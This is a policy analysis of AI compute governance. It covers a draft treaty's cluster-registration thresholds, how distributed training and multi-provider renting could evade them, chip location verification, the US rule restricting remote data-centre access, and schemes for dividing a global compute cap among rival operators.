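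Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because individuals very rarely own that many. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work on the same job. Internet connections outside data centres are slower than 25 gigabits per second, so hobbyists would be unlikely to break the rule by accident.

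The size also limits what one unregistered site can do. With H100s at 40 percent of their 10¹⁵ operations per second, the arithmetic is:

- 16 chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second
- 6.4 × 10¹⁵ × 31.5 million seconds = about 2 × 10²³ FLOP per year
- 10²⁴ ÷ (2 × 10²³) = about 5 years

The draft has several limits on training, and the site reaches them at very different times.

| Total work | What the figure means | One site at 40 percent | One site at full speed |
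|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Draft treaty: runs above this need approval and monitoring | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Draft treaty: ban on further training of an existing model | 6 months | 2.4 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Draft treaty: ban on training a new model | 5 years | 2 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU presumption of systemic risk | 50 years | 20 years |

Five years is longer than most developers would wait. While a long run is under way, chips and algorithms improve and budgets grow, so a rival who starts later can finish first with a better model. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, turned this into a formula for the longest run worth starting:

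T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates the result at about four and a half months for today's growth rates and about two years if a treaty greatly slowed progress. In two years, one site at 40 percent could perform about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is safely below the limit for new models but four times the limit for further training of old ones. Even if no one cheats across sites, the registration size therefore protects the first limit much better than the second.

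The calculation covers one site, but an owner with ten such sites has ten times the compute and may not have to register any of them. The draft forbids owners to split clusters to avoid registration, and it counts chips that work together as one cluster even if their links are slow. This is hard to enforce because an inspector who visits one small site sees a permitted number of chips and may not find out that they work with chips at other sites. The American rule on customers' access to compute covers linked data centres because of a similar problem.

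### When the work spreads over many sites

Slow links between sites used to make it very hard to split a training run. Researchers have since developed methods, known as distributed training, in which groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange results less often. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites work from Google DeepMind that cut the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold with similar results. The paper concludes that governments should use fixed sets only alongside measures that track or limit total compute.

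The same methods make size thresholds for registration less effective. Rahman estimates that a well-funded developer could train models above existing and proposed compute thresholds using only sites too small to require registration, though at a higher cost than in one data centre. The estimate comes from a simulator based mostly on much smaller experiments, so it is least certain for the largest runs. Like the treaty's drafters, Rahman works at MIRI, and he intends the result as a reason to strengthen the rules.

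Rahman rates six possible responses, with "burden" meaning the cost to people who aren't doing any forbidden training:

| Response | Against private groups | Against states | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
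| Limit on memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

These are one author's judgments, and nobody has tested the measures against a real attempt. Rahman recommends the last four. The first would mean cutting household internet speeds far below today's levels, and encryption of most traffic would hinder the second. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) is more open to having internet providers look for suspicious patterns, but concedes that competent adversaries might evade detection.

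**Memory limits.** A model has to fit in the memory of the chips that train it, and some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. A rule that counts only speed therefore lets some unregistered sites hold much larger models than others. Rahman proposes also registering any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory on its AI chips, the amount on 16 H100s, and the current draft of the treaty includes that figure. Rahman estimates that the addition would raise the cost of an illicit run of 10²⁵ FLOP by about half, and that matching the quality of the model would take about five times as many sites, which would give investigators more places they might find.

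Rahman expects little trouble for ordinary users because research workstations with four to eight chips would stay well under the limit, which is true of the H100 generation but not of newer chips. Each chip in Nvidia's GB200 rack has 192 gigabytes of memory. Eight of them have 1,536 gigabytes and are as fast as about 18 H100s, so a single eight-chip server would exceed both limits. Unless governments raise the limits, more universities and small companies will have to register with each generation of chips, but raising them would let every unregistered site do more computing.

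**Chip tracking.** A registry records who owns each chip and requires owners to report sales, transfers and disposals. It addresses the weakness of a site limit because it counts all of an owner's chips, wherever they are. Training over many sites is less efficient, so it needs more chips for the same result and is harder to hide from a registry. The paperwork would be modest for a company with a few data centres. Governments may object more strongly, and Barnett warns that some might be unwilling to register chips in sensitive military data centres.

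A registry is also useful only for the chips it covers. Barnett notes that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, which makes it feasible to start one. But the chips outside them could still be enough for a forbidden run. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) judged that smugglers were probably bringing large volumes of AI chips into China and that existing laws made it hard to collect detailed data. It drafted an addition to American export regulations that would require notification about AI chips. New sales are much easier to record than chips that changed hands years ago, so a registry started today would take years to become reasonably complete.

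Financial records could expose hidden sites, because their owners have to buy chips, rent space and pay staff. Rahman puts the total for large runs at hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Investigators already look for people who split bank deposits to stay under a reporting limit, and they could also look for repeated chip purchases just below the registration size. This requires no new hardware, but it gives officials access to the accounts of many companies that have done nothing wrong. Auditing only organisations already under suspicion would be less intrusive but would miss more. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may leave no usable records, and a government that runs its own hidden programme also controls the investigators.

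**Whistleblowing.** An operator with hundreds of sites needs more people to install and repair the equipment than one with a single building, and any of them might report it. The American securities regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties, and Rahman wants a similar scheme for unauthorised training. The US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would offer such rewards for reporting breaches of chip export rules, but not for reporting training itself. Rewards are cheap, could begin with the chips already in use, and intrude little on ordinary owners, though officials would have to sort through false or malicious reports. They would be much less effective in a country whose government ran the project, because whistleblowers could be imprisoned and the reward would have to come from abroad.

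Short-notice inspections could then confirm a tip. One discovered site may contain evidence about the rest of the operation, but losing it won't necessarily stop the run. Rahman therefore recommends coordinated inspections across the suspected network. Owners of innocent sites would have to admit inspectors with little warning, so inspectors would need reasonable grounds for choosing each site.

Halving the registration size to eight H100s would double the time one site needs to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, from five years to ten. It would also force someone hiding a run of a given size to use about twice as many sites. But eight H100s fit in one ordinary server, so the rule would cover many more laboratories and businesses. Inspectors with a fixed budget would have to spread their visits over more sites, most of them harmless. Barnett treats a lower size as a fallback in case memory limits prove insufficient,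 because it makes tracking harder and more intrusive.

### Ordinary computing

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, has a more basic objection to rules of this kind. He argues that AI compute is ordinary distributed computing and cannot be governed separately, because it uses the same mix of processors, networks, software and data as other digital services. Any rule broad enough to control AI would therefore also apply to much other computing, while a narrower rule could be evaded.

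The draft treaty supports part of this argument. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so they use a cluster's total capacity instead. Distributed training strengthens the objection because a group of small, separate sites looks much more like ordinary computing than a giant data centre does. But frontier developers still put most of their chips in large clusters because it is cheaper and faster. Governments can regulate those clusters by size without deciding whether AI is a separate kind of computing. Mueller's objection therefore seems stronger against a promise to control all AI compute than against rules for the largest sites.

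Rules that people can evade may still be worth having if evasion is expensive and slow. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, models actors who compare the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more of them have a reason to try. By the same reasoning, a rule that makes training more expensive keeps some of them out for a while. That could be enough for an export control meant to keep a rival a year or two behind, but it is not enough for the draft treaty, which is meant to prevent even one developer from building a superintelligence.

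The delay also shrinks as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take only 10²³ FLOP about two years from now, and one unregistered site could then reach it in six months.

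## United States export rules: location checks on chips and access limits at data centres

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, and it has to enforce these restrictions in places where it has no police powers. A restricted company can get round them by having chips smuggled in from a country that is allowed to buy them, or by renting chips in that country over the internet. Chips that report their location would help to expose smuggling, and in early December 2026 Congress was close to requiring them. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 covers renting by limiting how much computing a data centre may supply to companies from restricted countries without a licence.

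### Finding a chip by timing its replies

A chip that holds a secret signing key can show roughly where it is without a satellite receiver, which its owner could feed with false signals. The check takes three steps:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.

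Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes a time t, the chip can be no farther away than a signal travels in half that time:

distance ≤ signal speed × t ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km of the server. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, because radio links come close to it. The same reply would then put the chip within 1,500 km.

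The owner can't make the reply travel faster than light, and delaying it only makes the chip seem farther away. The owner also can't prepare the reply in advance, because nobody outside the server knows the random number until it arrives. Using a computer near the server to forward messages to a distant chip wouldn't help, because the messages would still have to travel all the way to the chip and back.

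A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one could come from a smuggled chip or a congested network. A rule based on this check has to require chips to pass it and treat a failure as a reason to investigate. The usefulness of a pass depends on geography. The table uses approximate straight-line distances to show how quickly a chip would have to reply to a server in each city to rule out a location in mainland China.

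| Server in | Distance to mainland China | Slowest useful reply, at fibre speed | Slowest useful reply, at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2,200 km | 22 ms | 14 ms |
| Bangkok | 830 km | 8.3 ms | 5.5 ms |
| Hanoi | 140 km | 1.4 ms | 0.9 ms |

In Singapore, the location check allows plenty of time for delays from indirect cables and busy equipment. In Hanoi, signing the number could take the chip all of the allowed time. Adding servers elsewhere helps because the chip must be within range of all of them, but it doesn't help much near a border.

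Even a perfect location check shows only where a chip is. It doesn't show whether the chip is idle or running at full speed, who is using it, or for what purpose. If a Chinese company rented a thousand chips in Malaysia, the chips would pass every check because they are in Malaysia.

The check also assumes that the secret key exists only inside the chip. An owner who copied the key into an ordinary computer could leave that computer in the approved data centre and ship the chip abroad. Someone must keep an accurate list of which key belongs to which chip, and someone other than the operator must control the server and its clock. Those jobs would probably fall to the manufacturer or a government, which would then know where all the participating chips are.

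### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version the same month. As introduced, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export. It also required exporters to tell the department if they had credible information that a chip had moved, gone to a different user or been tampered with. The department would therefore rely on the companies that sell the chips for much of its evidence.

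The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 was milder in at least one respect, because it would let some existing security practices count towards compliance. That could spare companies from adding duplicate features, but it could also weaken the bill if the Commerce Department accepted practices that only record where a chip was first installed. As of early December, Congress had not passed the defence legislation that was to include the bill, so location verification was not yet legally required.

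In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied in a public statement in August that the company's chips had no kill switches or backdoors and should not have any. He compared such features to the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in access for the government, in which researchers found security flaws.

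In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that would let data-centre operators monitor their chips. The software would read information from the chips but could not control them. Reuters reported that one feature would estimate a chip's location partly from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. A year later, Nvidia planned to make location tracking compulsory for certain foreign cloud providers. A company can require tracking by contract without waiting for Congress, but it can also choose which customers to exempt.

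Reber's objection is strong against a remote off-switch, which would let anyone who stole the controls shut down other people's machines. It is weaker against a location check, because the chip only has to sign a number, and the H100 already signs reports about itself for cloud customers. But foreign buyers can't easily confirm that the software or firmware does nothing else. Some may prefer chips from a supplier outside American control, despite any promises from Nvidia. How many sales Nvidia would lose depends on how good the alternatives are.

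Operators of isolated data centres have the more practical objection that their chips can't answer a server on the internet, and that connecting them for the check would expose them to attack. A verifier could put a sealed server inside the building, but someone would then have to make sure it wasn't moved along with the chips.

A smuggler could disconnect a chip to avoid location checks, but investigators would then have a serial number, a buyer and a last known location, which they now often lack. But chips also stop reporting when they break, lose power or sit in storage as spares. Meta attributed about 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to its Llama 3.1 training run to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. At that run's rate of hardware faults, a fleet of 10,000 chips would have about 110 a month. If a tenth of those put a chip out of service, about 11 chips a month would stop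 reporting for reasons unrelated to smuggling. A smuggler who took a few chips at a time could pass them off as failures unless inspectors asked to see the broken ones, though stealing a thousand at once would be much more conspicuous.

### Renting instead of buying

American officials were slower to deal with chip rental. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), an October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China or Macau. The rule left unclear whether this covered chips that a Chinese company used remotely while they stayed in, for example, Malaysia. Data centres in neighbouring countries began to meet Chinese demand for remote access, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

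The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that regulates exports, had encouraged the view that renting computing capacity was legal. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had advised that selling this capacity was not an export, because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology.

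The Biden administration tried a much broader approach in January 2025 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have limited how many chips most countries could import. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups:

- The United States and 18 allies could receive unlimited numbers of chips, except for companies from the embargoed group.
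- For arms-embargoed countries, including China, and for Macau, officials would presume that they should refuse a licence.
- Every other country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, which it could as much as double by giving the United States security commitments.

Small orders were exempt from licensing. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) gives the limit as 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient, or about 1,700 H100s. Certain trusted companies could get a single approval to build data centres in many countries if they kept at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries.

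The national allocations came closer than anything else in American export law to a shared cap on rival operators. Companies in one country would have drawn on the same total without having to disclose anything to each other, because a single government agency could count chips as it licensed the shipments. But the total covered chips entering a country and would not have shown who used them afterwards. The scheme also required every country outside the allied group to accept an American ceiling on its AI industry. After protests from industry and partner governments, as Morrison Foerster recounts, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded it, including its controls on the parameters of advanced AI models.

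### Twelve million TPP

The rule that replaced it, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), went on public display on 16 November and took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the government collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. The text uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", following an executive order. According to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting.

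Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies from restricted countries. Those are Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, among them China, Iran and North Korea. A company counts if it, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in one of them. At about 15,800 TPP for each H100, the threshold is:

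12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100s

The figure of 750 reported in the press comes from rounding the same calculation. Each chip in Nvidia's newer GB200 racks is as fast as about 2.5 H100s, so roughly 300 of them reach the threshold, and these fit in five racks of 72. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and compares it with the small-order exemption in the AI Diffusion Rule, which was more than twice as large. The comparison is loose because the exemption counted chips delivered to one recipient in a year, while the new threshold counts computing that restricted companies can use.

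Summaries of the rule differ on how to count access by several restricted customers. The National Law Review describes a threshold for access by "a company", which suggests a separate allowance for each customer. WilmerHale and Morrison Foerster write of access by "companies", which could mean that an operator must add its restricted customers together. Two Chinese customers with 500 H100s each would be under the threshold on the first reading and well over it on the second. A cautious operator would count them together until the bureau clarifies the rule.

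Like other limits on speed, the threshold ignores how long the chips run. A customer that uses 700 H100s for a year at 40 percent of full speed performs about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and stays below the threshold. A customer that uses 800 for one day at the same rate exceeds it, despite performing only about 3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a three-hundredth as much. Ignoring duration makes the rule easy to apply, because an operator can check a booking before the work starts, but it also lets customers stay below the threshold by running fewer chips for longer.

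The rule counts "linked data centers" together to stop operators from dividing a large customer among several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, describes one such network already on sale, which joins two data centres 83 kilometres apart over dedicated fibre and appears to customers as one cluster. A signal takes only about 0.4 milliseconds to cross that distance.

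Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to restricted customers from the rest. The rule may lead operators to build less connected networks, which would slow a large training run across their sites. It could also lead them to separate their networks only formally, while customers link the chips themselves. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s from each of three unrelated providers has 2,100. The definition seems to describe how facilities are networked, so it is unclear whether links made by the customer's own software would count. Even if they did, no provider could see the customer's contracts with the other two.

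### What an operator has to know

In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable as well as certainty. A supplier can't protect itself by failing to ask. If a foreign data centre won't or can't provide enough information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) adds that the supplier can still go ahead if it resolves the doubt first.

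To show that they had no such knowledge, suppliers have to obtain and keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. When suppliers provide chips without a licence, they must warn the recipient that a later change to a restricted use will need approval. Enforcement therefore happens partly in the data centre's contracts and accounts department and partly at the supplier, which can withhold the next delivery.

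Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule also covers customers that train or provide models for restricted companies. An operator therefore needs to know its customers' names and some information about who their customers are, and its own records can supply only part of that information.

| What the operator needs to know | What its own records show | What it has to learn elsewhere |
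|---|---|---|
| How much computing the customer can use | Chips reserved, hours billed | What the customer rents from other providers |
| Who ultimately owns the customer | The name on the contract, the source of payment | Owners behind holding companies and nominees |
| Whom the work is for | The customer's own statement, if the contract asks for one | The customer's agreements with other companies |
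| Whether sites are linked | Links in the operator's own network | Links that customers make between different providers |
| Whether the system only makes recommendations | Chip use and network traffic | What the code does and what data it uses |

Two customers of an imaginary Malaysian data centre with 4,000 H100s illustrate these gaps. The first is a Singapore company that rents 1,000 chips. A Chinese firm owns it through a Cayman Islands holding company. The rental needs a licence because the ultimate parent is Chinese, but the operator will learn this only if someone traces the ownership. The second customer, from Japan, rents 1,000 chips to train a model for a Chinese carmaker. Nothing in its ownership is suspicious, and its bill would look the same if the model were for Toyota.

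A third customer, a Chinese laboratory, rents 700 chips in Malaysia from one company and 700 in Brazil from another. Each provider can honestly report that the customer is below the threshold. To add the two figures, someone would have to match customer records from both companies, and the summaries of the rule describe no common register for this. The bureau could request the records after it became suspicious. Audits of computing sold to customers could match the records more systematically, but competing providers would have to trust the auditors with their customer lists.

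Better checks on ownership would solve the first case more often than the others. Banks already trace the owners of companies, and data centres can buy similar services. But a Chinese company could take over a customer in the second year of a three-year contract, even if the customer was acceptable when it signed. Operators would therefore have to repeat the check, and suppliers would have to ask about customers long after they delivered the chips. The National Law Review recommends that suppliers keep looking for such changes after delivery.

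### Recommendation systems and existing customers

The rule makes an exception for "commercial recommender systems", such as those online shops use to choose which products to display. According to the definition quoted by WilmerHale, a qualifying system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" things to users. It must not generate new content, and the exporter must also report the arrangement to the bureau.

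The bureau's reason is that these systems don't pose the same national security threat. But the chips that rank videos can also train a language model, so the exception depends on what the customer runs on them from day to day. If a Chinese retailer rents 900 H100s for recommendations and starts training a chatbot on them at night, the arrangement no longer qualifies, even though the customer and the number of chips are the same. The operator might notice different patterns of network traffic or chip use. But a customer can disguise those, and recommendation systems vary a great deal, so in most cases the operator would be relying on the customer's word.

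The export rule treats a switch to a prohibited use as a new transfer of the chips, even if nobody moves them. Anyone who has the chips may then need a licence, including an operator that had no part in importing them. WilmerHale notes that data centres run by American companies are not exempt, and Morrison Foerster says that putting American chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the control either. The United States can therefore set policy for chips that left its territory years ago, although it has no physical control over them.

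Data centres that already supplied a significant amount of computing to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions". The bureau decides applications case by case, so the rule doesn't ban the business outright. Legal 500 notes that it is unclear what happens to an operator that has applied but has no licence by the deadline.

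Applying could also draw attention to past conduct. WilmerHale reports that the bureau considers an older rule to have covered some rentals already, such as those where a restricted company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing. The bureau says companies that broke the older rule should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about past deployments contestable. An operator that expected trouble over its old contracts might end them instead of applying, which would achieve the rule's aim at some cost to the operator. It might also keep quiet about the contracts and hope its suppliers don't ask about them.

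### Five countries with stricter rules

In addition to limiting data-centre access, the rule now requires a licence for advanced chips to enter or change hands in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. The bureau sees a higher than normal risk in these countries that chips will be diverted to restricted users. The government can add more countries.

Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt from this requirement if the supplier sends monthly reports. The first reports were due on 1 December 2026, according to Dechert. The National Law Review says each report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The bureau will be able to use these reports to add up reported deliveries to exempt companies in the five countries, which it couldn't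 do from data centres' scattered customer records.

A delivery record becomes less reliable once someone can move the chips. Location checks could keep the records current by showing whether the chips in a January report were still in Malaysia in June. They would also make the country licence easier to enforce, since it depends on where the chips are. But the bureau would learn nothing from them about the imaginary Japanese customer or the Chinese laboratory with two providers, because in both cases the chips never leave the approved buildings.

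Local governments could supply some of the missing information. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Those figures would help reveal undeclared chips but wouldn't identify the data centres' customers. The United States has also threatened import restrictions and tighter export licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. Such threats may persuade a government that wants American chips to cooperate, but they also make it easier for that government to see the arrangement as an American policy imposed on its companies.

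### Legal authority and penalties

The bureau may not have the power to do all of this. Export law clearly lets it control shipments of chips, but the new rule also appears to cover a service that foreign companies provide with chips they already own. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to cloud computing, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. Congress had not passed that bill when the bureau issued the rule. The restrictions on new shipments seem legally safer than the requirement that existing data centres get a licence to keep serving their customers.

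The bureau can refuse a licence for the next shipment, so a data centre that needs newer chips every few years has a strong reason to comply. A data centre that already has enough chips has less to lose. The rule gives the bureau no way to switch those chips off, whereas a licence checked by each chip would. The bureau can impose fines, seek prosecutions or put a company on a trade blacklist, but all of these take time, and a customer with 2,000 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about five months.

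## One global limit divided among operators without a shared controller

Under the American rule, a provider can't see what its customers rent elsewhere. Similarly, an operator that shares a cap with others can't tell from its own records whether its next job fits under the cap.

Let L be the cap, n the number of enforcement points, and uᵢ the compute that enforcement point i has used so far. At every moment, this must hold:

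u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ ≤ L

Suppose three rival operators share a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP for the year. Each can perform 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s at full speed. Running continuously at that rate, they would together use up the cap in 93 hours, so they can't wait until the end of the year to add up their usage.

### Three ways to divide a cap

The simplest method is to give each operator a fixed share in advance. The shares add up to L, so the total stays within the cap if each operator stays within its share, and nobody has to report anything to a rival. But fixed shares waste capacity when demand is uneven. Suppose each operator gets about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and they need 6, 2 and 1 × 10²⁵. Their combined need is below the cap, yet the first operator must stop with 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of work undone while the other two leave 3.7 × 10²⁵ unused. They could trade shares, as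 companies trade pollution permits, but rivals would learn from an offer to sell who has compute to spare.

A central ledger avoids this waste by keeping one balance for all operators. They can't exceed the limit if they must ask before each job and the ledger handles requests one at a time, but they can if they only report jobs they have already run. Either way, whoever keeps the ledger learns when each operator is busy and how much it is running, which is roughly what the operators want to hide.

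The third method uses expiring allowances. An operator draws a block of compute from a shared pool, uses it without asking anyone, and then draws another. Each block comes out of the pool when it is issued, so the blocks can never total more than L. A block of 10²⁴ FLOP would last one of these operators 2.8 hours at full speed. If each operator holds one block at a time, at most 3 percent of the cap is issued but unused.

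The expiry date stops operators from hoarding blocks, but reclaiming a lapsed block is harder under a cap on total work than under a limit on speed. Bandwidth is free for someone else once its reservation lapses, whereas the pool can take back only the part of a compute allowance that the operator didn't use. Without a reliable report of how much that was, the pool has to treat the whole block as used.

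| | Fixed shares | Ledger with periodic reports | Expiring allowances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshoot, if everyone is honest | None | Up to the work done since the last reports | None |
| Idle capacity | Large when demand is uneven | Almost none | At most the blocks already issued |
| What others learn | Only the size of each share | The keeper sees each operator's use | The keeper sees how often each operator draws |
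| If contact is lost | Nothing changes | The operator stops, or its work goes uncounted | The operator finishes its block and stops |

A ledger or pool also needs a keeper whom all three rivals accept. They could do without a keeper if each kept a copy of the ledger and all agreed on the order of entries before any took effect. But then each operator could see its rivals' draws, unless they encrypted the entries, and nobody could draw a new block while too few copies were connected. Expiring allowances seem the best compromise of the three options, mainly because a broken connection would not stop work immediately or let it continue uncounted.

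### The cost of late reports

The overshoot under a ledger with periodic reports has a simple upper limit. Let rᵢ be the fastest rate at which operator i can compute. Let d be the longest time between doing some work and the moment when everyone can stop because of it, including the wait for the next report and the time it takes to halt a job. When the reported total reaches L, the reports can be missing at most rᵢ × d of each operator's work. Therefore:

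overshoot ≤ (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) × d

For the three operators, with a delay of ten minutes:

3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second × 600 seconds = 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP

That is 0.18 percent of the cap. The overshoot grows in proportion to the delay:

| Delay | Largest overshoot | Share of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.18% |
| 1 hour | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.1% |
| 1 day | 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 26% |
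| 1 week | 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 181% |

The operators can avoid overshooting altogether by stopping when the reported total reaches L minus the largest possible overshoot. This safety margin is 0.18 percent of the cap with ten-minute reports and about a quarter of the cap with daily reports. A report is only a few bytes long, so there is no technical reason to send it only once a day. The objection to frequent reports is commercial, since they would show operators their rivals' training schedules in detail.

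The formula also needs each operator's correct maximum rate. An operator that installs more chips raises the maximum overshoot, and the formula omits undeclared clusters. If an operator loses contact and keeps working, the delay has no upper limit. One of the three operators could add 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 8.6 percent of the cap, if it were cut off for a day. A rule that makes operators stop after an hour without confirmation would reduce this to 0.36 percent.

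### Distributed rate limiting

Internet companies have faced a version of this problem for years. A company with ten data centres may want to limit one customer's total traffic to 100 megabits per second. If every site allows 100, the customer could use 1,000. If every site allows 10, the customer gets its full 100 only when its traffic is spread evenly across the sites.

*Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting* (Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues, 2007) describes limiters that share one limit with no central controller. Each limiter measures the traffic arriving at its own site and, several times a second, sends its latest figures to a few other limiters chosen at random. Those limiters pass the information on in the same way, so each can estimate the traffic across the whole network. The researchers tested two ways of using these estimates.

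In *global random drop*, every limiter discards packets with the same probability:

drop probability = (total demand − limit) ÷ total demand

If demand is 12.5 megabits per second and the limit is 10, each limiter drops a fifth of its packets. The senders detect the losses and slow down.

In *flow proportional share*, each site has its own limit, which changes with its share of the demand:

local limit = L × wᵢ ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

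The weight wᵢ is roughly the number of connections at site i that would go faster if the local limit were higher. A site that is using its whole local limit estimates this number by dividing the limit by the speed of its fastest connection. A site that isn't using its whole limit sets its weight so that the limit drops to what it is using, which frees the rest for busier sites.

The basic test split ten connections three to seven between two limiters, with a total limit of 10 megabits per second. Both methods held the total close to 10 when averaged over one-second periods, and divided it roughly three to seven. Global random drop was more erratic over tenths of a second. In a larger test with a limit of 50 megabits per second, global random drop failed to hold the total with more than 50 limiters. Flow proportional share still worked with 490, the most the test equipment could handle, and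 its messages took up less than 3 percent of the permitted traffic.

Raghavan and colleagues also ran ten web servers across North America under a shared limit of 5 megabits per second. When all the demand moved to four of the servers, fixed shares of a tenth each would have held those four to a combined 2 megabits per second. Flow proportional share let them use the full 5, with occasional bursts above that limit.

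Delay pushed traffic over the limit even with only two limiters. When Torre, Chang and Wang rebuilt the two-limiter test in *Distributed Rate Limiter*, global random drop peaked near 20 megabits per second against a limit of 10, because each limiter began dropping packets only after it had received outdated figures. They got closer to the original results by starting to drop packets at 90 percent of the limit when traffic was rising, and by dropping 50 percent more packets than the formula required once demand passed the limit. The total still settled at about 10.4 megabits per second. Flow proportional share stayed near the limit without these changes.

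The theory is less settled than the tests suggest. Raghavan and colleagues proved that flow proportional share stays at the right division once it reaches it, but not that it will always reach it. In *Fully Decentralized Emulation of Best-Effort and Processor Sharing Queues*, Stanojević and Shorten criticised the existing methods as unpredictable and hard to analyse, and proposed two alternatives with a firmer mathematical basis.

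A cap on AI compute couldn't use global random drop, because a training run can't lose a fifth of its operations at random and still work. Flow proportional share is easier to adapt. Operators could keep local limits that always add up to L and move unused compute to whoever needs it. They would have to subtract past use first, because a traffic limit resets every second, while FLOP already used count against the compute limit for the whole year.

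### When the limiters belong to rivals

The limiters in these tests had one owner, who wanted the limit to work and had no reason to program any of them to report false data. If all 490 lost contact with each other, they could together allow 490 times the limit. Raghavan and colleagues suggest that each limiter should lower its own estimate of the total limit when it loses a connection, so that a completely disconnected system falls back to fixed shares. This is a sensible way to handle accidental failures, but they left deliberate attacks and false reports to future work.

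Rivals under a compute cap would have reasons to exaggerate their demand and understate their use. Exaggerating demand raises an operator's local limit. If three operators each have a true weight of 1 and one claims 4, its share rises from a third of the cap to two thirds. Understating use keeps some of an operator's work off the ledger. If all three run at the same speed and one reports only half of its work, the ledger records 2.5 units for every 3 performed, so when it shows 10²⁶ FLOP the true total is 1.2 × 10²⁶. This 20 percent overshoot is over a hundred times the overshoot from ten-minute delays.

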